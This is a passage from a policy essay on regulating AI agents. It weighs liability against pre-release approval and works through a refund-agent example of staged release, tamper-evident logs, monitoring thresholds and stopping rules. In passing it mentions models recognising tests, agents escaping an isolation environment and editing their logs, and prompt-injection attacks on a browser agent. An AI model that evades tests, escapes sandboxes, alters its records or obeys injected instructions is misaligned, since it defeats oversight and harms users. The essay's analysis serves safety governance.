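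They found that when regulation and liability are used together, the minimum precautions regulators require should be lower than if regulation worked alone. A company that only just meets the minimum can still lose in court, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages further care. This is promising for AI, since a regulator may be able to identify plainly inadequate precautions long before it knows the ideal ones.

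Their argument applies well to agents because there is little settled law on what counts as reasonable care. It is unclear, for example, whether a retailer must check every payment, a sample, or only those that customers complain about. A regulator could at least require records and a limit on each payment, and leave a court to decide whether a particular retailer should have done more.

Combining a minimum standard for release with liability for harm fails if meeting the standard protects a company from being sued. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that full federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law, but in 2009 it decided that approval of a drug's label generally does not. Any AI licensing law would need to settle whether a license blocks lawsuits.

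Legislators have moved back and forth on liability. After California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, state proposals shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). A federal bill in 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would have classed AI systems as products and created a right to sue, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The SAFE AI Act would now base liability on what a model does. If courts did not also require proof of carelessness, the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues studied would matter less, but a developer could have to pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

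### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, its term for releasing models in steps and learning from each one. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. *Our Approach to AI Safety*, which OpenAI published two months later, added that "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making AI safer, because no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

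In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single dramatic event, which would justify treating early systems with great caution. It now saw AI development as a continuous series of improving systems, and thought developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

There are good reasons to let developers release agents without prior approval. Real use reveals faults that tests miss. Strict approval could also leave the most capable systems in the hands of a few companies, with everyone else poorly prepared for them, because developers can keep building stronger models without releasing them.

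But developers can only learn from failures that someone notices, and many agent failures go unnoticed. Releasing agents in steps also helps little if each step is too short for problems to come to light. OpenAI released three families of models in about five months, while Australia waited almost three months to hear about the Medicare breach. The risk may also fall on people who never agreed to use the product, as it did with Hugging Face.

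In his 2023 essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if deployment became too dangerous, and that independent review before training might one day be important. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models that same year. Iterative deployment and approval are therefore compatible in principle. A regulator could use what people had learned from each step when deciding whether to approve the next.

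### The argument for precaution

Supporters of approval begin their case with irreversible harms. Even while vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that the incidents of that summer showed the need to examine models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". They asked for government standards and mandatory audits.

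Their other argument is that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, as saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. A regulator with the power of approval can block a model when the developer hasn't made a convincing case for its safety, without having to prove it dangerous. Without that power, officials may spend months gathering evidence while millions of people use the model.

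The strongest objection to requiring approval is that a regulator may have no better evidence than the developer. Test results set only a weak upper limit on how often rare failures occur, and may set none if the model recognises that it is being tested. The regulator would have to refuse every model if it demanded proof of safety, or approve models without knowing whether they were safe if it accepted the usual tests. The public might then trust an approved agent more than it should, as pilots and airlines did with the certified 737 MAX.

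An examination can still find faults. I think the reply is a good argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against requiring approval at all. Kelsey declined to accept poor evidence that thalidomide was safe, without having proved that it caused malformations.

Delaying a release harms potential users as well as the developer. A hospital may wait longer for a better diagnostic tool, and defenders may wait longer for a model that finds security flaws. The harm to defenders is currently smaller than it looks, because software maintainers already receive reports of flaws far faster than they can fix them.

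### Could a regulator keep up?

A legal requirement for approval will have little effect unless the agency that examines the models has the staff and tools to assess every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about CAISI in comments on one proposed framework.

The length of each review matters as much as the number of staff. Suppose five developers each release a new family of models every two months, which makes 30 a year. The FDA aims to complete a standard drug review in about ten months. At that speed, the regulator would be reviewing 25 families at once, and developers would have replaced each one several times before receiving an answer. GPT-5.6 launched publicly 13 days after its limited preview. If reviews took that long, the regulator would have about one family to review at a time, but 13 days is very little time to examine a model.

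Deadlines can also make approval decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems, though FDA staff disputed their analysis. An AI regulator under pressure from a developer, and from a president eager to stay ahead of China, would find it hard to ask for more time.

Private verifiers could add capacity. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs an organization called Fathom, supported the July FRONTIER Act, arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that competing verifiers could adapt. However, a developer that chooses and pays its verifier may choose a lenient one. Under the bill, the government would license verifiers, and an official watchdog would report each year on their independence. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government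 assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Schiff has also argued for independent monitors inside the companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Monitors already there would not have to learn about each model from the beginning.

#### Protecting the largest companies

Requiring approval can protect established companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and wait months for a decision. When OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, critics suspected that it partly wanted this protection. A law can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company would have had to hire a verifier for continuing assessment only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. But a smaller company's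 model may be just as dangerous, and the company is less able to pay for any harm it causes.

Large companies may also benefit from weak rules. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make dangerous releases even harder to stop, and could prevent stronger laws from passing. Legislators therefore have to watch for rules that block either competitors or regulators.

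### Downloadable models and harm before release

Approval before release matters most for downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made the most powerful developers submit their models for government testing before release, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill treated open publication as deployment.

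Approval is also hardest to enforce for models that anyone can download. An American regulator cannot stop a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek from publishing a model. The law could forbid American businesses to use it, and a retailer would probably obey, but a fraudster would not. Anyone who downloads an approved model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the regulator will not have approved the retrained version. A regulator would have to test how easily outsiders could do this before approving the release, because it could not undo the release afterwards.

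A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent harm during training and testing. The SAFE AI Act would reach further than the MONITOR Act's licence because it would require tests before internal use. It is unclear whether it would have covered OpenAI's hacking test. If running an unreleased model in a test counts as internal deployment, the evaluators would have had to test the model before OpenAI could. Their tests might have required removing the same safeguards, and so carried the same danger.

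For dangerous tests, a regulator could instead examine the place where the developer runs them. In OpenAI's case, the shared software server would have been an obvious thing to check. A similar rule already applies to British nuclear operators, who may need a safety case even for an operation that produces nothing for sale.

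## How can assurance and incident learning be combined for agents?

A company approves an agent at one point in time, but the agent, its customers and the fraudsters will change afterwards. The company can plan for this before release by limiting the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it, making faults easier to notice, and deciding in advance when to stop the agent. This design work reduces the harm done before the company can learn from a failure that gets through.

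### Permissions that depend on what can be undone

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) says that how closely an operator should watch an agent depends on three factors: the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", such as a lasting memory or the freedom to choose its own tools. The report classes financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. Where the risk is high, it recommends automated real-time monitoring that either halts the agent or alerts a person.

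The refund agent's stakes are modest, but its payments are hard to reverse. The retailer could make them easier to reverse by holding each refund for a day. It would immediately send the amount and the last digits of the account to the address the request came from, so that the right Maria Silva could object before the money left.

A mistake is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may need hours or days to notice an agent's error. A one-day hold would give customers who read their email daily time to catch a mistake, but ten minutes would be too short for almost everyone. The retailer might let the agent look up orders freely and pay small refunds after the hold, but require a clerk's approval for any email containing a postal address.

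### Checkable evidence from every run

Permissions limit what an agent may do, but they do not show whether it completed its task. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness, the software that controls an agent's access to the world, should block dangerous actions and refuse to accept a task as finished until the record of the run contains proof that it was done. They call this a runtime contract because software enforces it during every run, however the developer trained the model.

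The proof has to be "hard evidence", which a fixed program can check without trusting the agent, such as a test it can rerun or the state of a database. An agent's written reasoning is only soft evidence. For a refund, the software could require that the request came from the email address on the order, that the warehouse had scanned the returned item, and that the money was going to the customer who placed the order. It should check all three before the payment goes out. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a check at the end of a task can stop a false report of success but cannot undo a destructive action.

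They also want to protect the record from tampering by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry would then invalidate all the codes after it. This would expose an agent that edited its log, as long as the retailer kept a copy of the latest code where the agent could not reach it. The hashes would not show whether an entry was true when the agent wrote it.

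Ng and colleagues examined 52 reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and concluded that a layered harness would have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. The exception involved Meta's game-playing system CICERO, where they thought the problem lay mainly in the system's goals.

The figure of 40 out of 52 is probably too optimistic. After an incident, it is easy to name a rule that would have stopped it, and the survey does not count the useful work that such rules would also have blocked. The survey also assumes that each layer of the harness works, but six months after it ended, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them.

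Their review of 12 agent systems involved less guesswork because it recorded what the public documentation described. Eleven captured the agent's tool output and nine captured file changes, but only two clearly required evidence before accepting work as complete. One of those two was a benchmark, not a product. Most developers therefore already collect useful records but leave the checking to the user.

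### Staged release and the chance of noticing a fault

Staged release means giving a system to more users or more permissions in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. Suppose the retailer gives the agent a random 1 percent of its refunds for 30 days. The agent runs 10,000 times a day, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs causes about three wrong payments over that period, which cost at most £150.

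How much the retailer learns depends on q, the probability that a wrong payment is noticed, which also appeared in the formula for failures before a correction. The expected number of noticed wrong payments is 3q, and if wrong payments are rare and independent, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − e^(−3q). If q is 0.02, that chance is about 6 percent. If the retailer checks payments independently and raises q to 0.5, it is about 78 percent.

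| Share of refunds | Wrong payments in 30 days | Chance of noticing any, if q is 0.02 | Chance of noticing any, if q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 6% | 78% |
| 10% | 30 | 45% | Almost certain |
| 100% | 300 | 99.8% | Almost certain |

The retailer learns very little from a small release without good detection. Such a release limits the harm while it lasts, but a month without complaints is almost no reason to move to the next stage. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing the fault at 1 percent of full exposure, the retailer would need 60 days if q were 0.5 and more than four years if q were 0.02.

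The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. If nobody notices a wrong payment in 300,000 runs, the upper bound of 1 in 100,000 applies only to failures that people notice. The bound on all failures is 3/(300,000 × q). With q at 0.02, this is 1 in 2,000, or up to 500 wrong payments a day after full release. With q at 0.5, it is 1 in 50,000, or up to 20 a day, still far above the one a day the safety case allows.

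The retailer can estimate q by planting mistakes. For example, it could add 100 refunds that wrongly go to accounts it controls and count how many its checks find. The estimate will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones.

The first stage also has to resemble full use. Suppose engineers protect privacy by giving the trial agent the records of a random 1 percent of customers. When one Maria Silva asks for a refund, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that those records include the other, so the agent will rarely confuse the two until the release widens. A control framework from LatticeFlow AI recommends starting with trained users, restricted tools and low-risk systems. This reduces harm, but trained users may write clearer requests than angry customers.

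Some problems appear only when many agents work together, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating. In a report on such systems, the Gradient Institute recommends combining simulations and observation with a gradual, staged increase in exposure.

#### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic released a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a person's web browser. In tests, attackers who hid instructions in web content succeeded 23.6 percent of the time when the agent acted without asking. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that new safeguards cut this to 11.2 percent. Anthropic also blocked the agent from some high-risk categories of website, and the agent asked users before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data.

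The programmer Simon Willison called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. His objection is strongest when the agent acts alone, a mode Anthropic did not recommend. The default settings involved the user much more.

The test results later improved. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that known types of attack succeeded less than 0.08 percent of the time against a version running on Claude Opus 4.8, though it still warns users of some risk. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack from the evaluation first developed for the pilot succeeded against three newer models. These results support a wider release than the early ones did. But test results do not show how much Anthropic learned from people who used the pilot. Attackers can also invent methods that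 an old test does not include.

### A safety case with monitored assumptions

Developers can also use each stage of release to test the assumptions in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues left open when and how developers should update a case after deployment. Mirto and colleagues argue that developers must keep renewing their evidence as long as an agent is in use.

Engineers who work on self-driving cars have a method for this. They attach a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, it counts as evidence against that claim. The retailer could do the same, with thresholds such as these:

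| Assumption | What the retailer measures | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays the same | The version number for each run | Any change: rerun the tests |
| Requests resemble the test requests | The share in languages nobody tested | Above 2 percent: clerks handle them |
| The agent has no other route to the money | Differences between bank withdrawals and the payment service's log | Any unexplained difference: stop payments |
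| Clerks properly check refunds above £50 | The share of planted errors they approve | Above one in ten: give each clerk fewer cases |

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses indicators to calculate confidence in each claim. After r good observations and s bad ones, belief in the claim is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), so uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the paper's example, software found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

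Belief based only on counts responds slowly to failures. After 300,000 correct refunds, one wrong payment would lower it from 99.9993 to 99.9990 percent. Herd and colleagues therefore let confidence rise gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold, but move belief to disbelief as soon as the indicator violates it. They deliberately depart from standard probability theory to get this faster response, so the result is better used as a warning than as an estimate of the failure rate. They demonstrated the method in a driving simulation, not on an AI agent.

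Silent failures would undermine this method. If the retailer's indicator counted complaints, confidence would rise every month that nobody noticed a wrong payment. The indicator should count only payments that a person or independent software has checked.

### When should the retailer stop the agent?

A company under pressure will find it easier to follow a stopping rule that it wrote before release. The retailer's safety case allows one wrong payment a day. If q is 0.5, the retailer would notice about one wrong payment every two days at that rate and five a day with the hidden fault. Suppose the retailer stops automatic payments whenever it confirms four wrong payments in one day. An agent that met its target would trigger the rule by chance about once in 570 days. The faulty agent would have a 73 percent chance of triggering it on the first day and 93 percent within two days.

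If q were 0.02, the same rule would be nearly useless. The retailer would notice one wrong payment every five days on average, and four or more in a single day about once in 48 years.

More serious events need a lower threshold. If the agent approves its own payment above £50 even once, the retailer should stop payments immediately, because that event disproves the claim that the agent cannot do so. A blocked attempt is a near miss and should at least lead somebody to reassess the claim.

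Stopping the agent would leave clerks to handle a million refunds a day. At one minute each, that would take about 2,000 clerks, whom the retailer no longer employs. Holding all payments for longer would give investigators some time. Once investigators know that the fault affects only customers who share a name and postcode, clerks can take over those customers' 1,000 requests a day, which is about 17 hours of work.

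### What an incident changes in the safety case

Suppose investigators trace the wrong payments to customers like the two Maria Silvas. The retailer should record this as a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a template for such records. A shortened version for the refund agent might look like this:

| Entry | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | The agent chooses the account of the customer who placed the order |
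| Description | It gets one in 100 requests wrong when customers share a name and postcode |
| Trigger | Four confirmed wrong payments in one day |
| Underlying assumption | The tests included enough of these customers |
| Potential impact | Up to £50 for each wrong payment, and possibly a leak of personal details |
| Response | Customers sign in, and the payment service pays whoever signed in |
| Remaining risk | Customers who cannot sign in, and past victims whom nobody has found |

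Someone then has to find out what else relied on the same evidence. If the team had tested 50 requests from such customers, the faulty agent would have passed all 50 about 60 percent of the time, so any other claim that rests on those tests would also be in doubt. The agent may use the same method to match customers when it answers emails, so the claim that it sends personal details only to the right person needs new evidence.

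The payment service still blocks second refunds, but this may now cause harm. If the agent recorded the mistaken refund against the other Maria Silva's order, the service will reject her request when she returns her own coat. The £50 limit is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Before payments restart, the retailer should have to show what caused the fault, that the correction works, and that its checks would catch a recurrence. About one request in 1,000 is of this kind, so an error rate of one in 1,000 among them would use up the whole allowance of one wrong payment in a million runs. If the retailer relied on the model to make fewer errors, it would need more than 3,000 error-free tests, because 3,000 would establish only that rate. If it required customers to sign in, engineers could check most of the correction by reading the code. The retailer could test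 its checks by planting wrong payments between customers with similar names.

The corrected agent should then go back to an earlier stage of release. In July 2026, OpenAI repaired its server and resumed testing with the same agents. The repair would not have been enough if OpenAI had first been required to show that the agents would not repeat their behaviour.

### Approving future changes in advance

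The retailer changes its agent every week and cannot go through a full review each time. American regulators have the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. In 2019, the agency proposed letting manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" so that it could approve some future changes along with the original device.

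The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes each intended change, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan, but a significant change outside the plan will probably need one. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

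The plan must set the pass mark before testing. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, because repeated testing can let a bad version through. A version with a 10 percent chance of passing one test has a 41 percent chance of passing at least one of five.

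The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because small losses in performance could otherwise accumulate. If each update were allowed to make 5 percent more errors than the last, the tenth could make 63 percent more than the original.

One company used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

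Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers behind the figures think there are unidentified barriers. The idea is promising but has only a short record so far.

For the refund agent, a plan could cover reworded instructions, support for another language and a change of payment provider, each with its own tests. Letting the agent change delivery addresses would be a new use and would need a new safety case. Replacing the underlying model is the hardest case. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an FDA plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement or new intended uses. The retailer could adopt a stricter rule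 that a new model must pass every original test and then start again by handling 1 percent of refunds. That would work only if the supplier kept the old model available in the meantime.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A vague plan could let a company make almost any change without review.

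### Alarms, privacy, commercial pressure and cost

More monitoring produces more alarms. If software wrongly flags one correct refund in 1,000, the retailer gets about 1,000 false alarms a day alongside five real ones, and tired clerks may start dismissing them all. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that 71 percent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They recommend concentrating monitoring on the riskiest uses. A check that uses little computing power can also screen everything and pass only suspicious cases to one that uses more. This design helped Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one safeguard from 23 percent to about 1 percent. If a second check removed 95 percent of the retailer's false alarms and kept the real ones, clerks would have about 55 cases a day.

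Relying entirely on fixed limits would reduce this monitoring, but Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits protect only against failures that somebody predicted. The £50 limit, for example, would not stop many small payments to the wrong people.

Logs create a privacy risk because they gather customers' names, addresses and complaints in one place. An automatic check in Claude for Chrome examines the user's latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy. Srikumar and Nguyen want designers to decide from the start what a log contains, who can read it and how long the company keeps it. The retailer's recipient check only tests whether two email addresses match, so most staff would not have to see either address. An investigator may still need the full email to find the cause. The retailer could lock those records away and delete them after a fixed period, which would reduce the conflict between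 privacy and investigation but not remove it.

Commercial pressure to widen a release is harder to deal with, because poor detection makes an agent look better. With q at 0.02, a manager who wants to move beyond 1 percent of refunds has a 94 percent chance of detecting no errors in the first month despite the fault. Better checks cost money and would probably delay the launch. The company can reduce this temptation by writing down the conditions for each stage in advance, including a minimum share of planted errors that its checks must find. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch should decide whether the agent has met those conditions. A company can still change its own rules, so for dangerous agents a regulator or outside auditor would need to enforce them.

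Small developers may not be able to afford this. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Its later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that agent-building software does not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest sampling, as in network security, where companies may log only one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling saves money but catches common problems more reliably than rare ones. If the retailer logged one run in 1,000, it would record one wrong payment about every 100 days. It would do better to keep a short record of every payment and store the agent's full reasoning only for a sample and for payments that a check flags.

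A shop with 10,000 refunds a day would also learn little from staged release. Its full traffic equals the traffic in the large retailer's first stage, and at 1 percent of that the fault would occur about once in 1,000 days. The shop could still cap each refund and make customers sign in, since neither control depends on seeing a rare failure first. It would have to rely on the supplier and on reports from other shops for evidence about the model itself.
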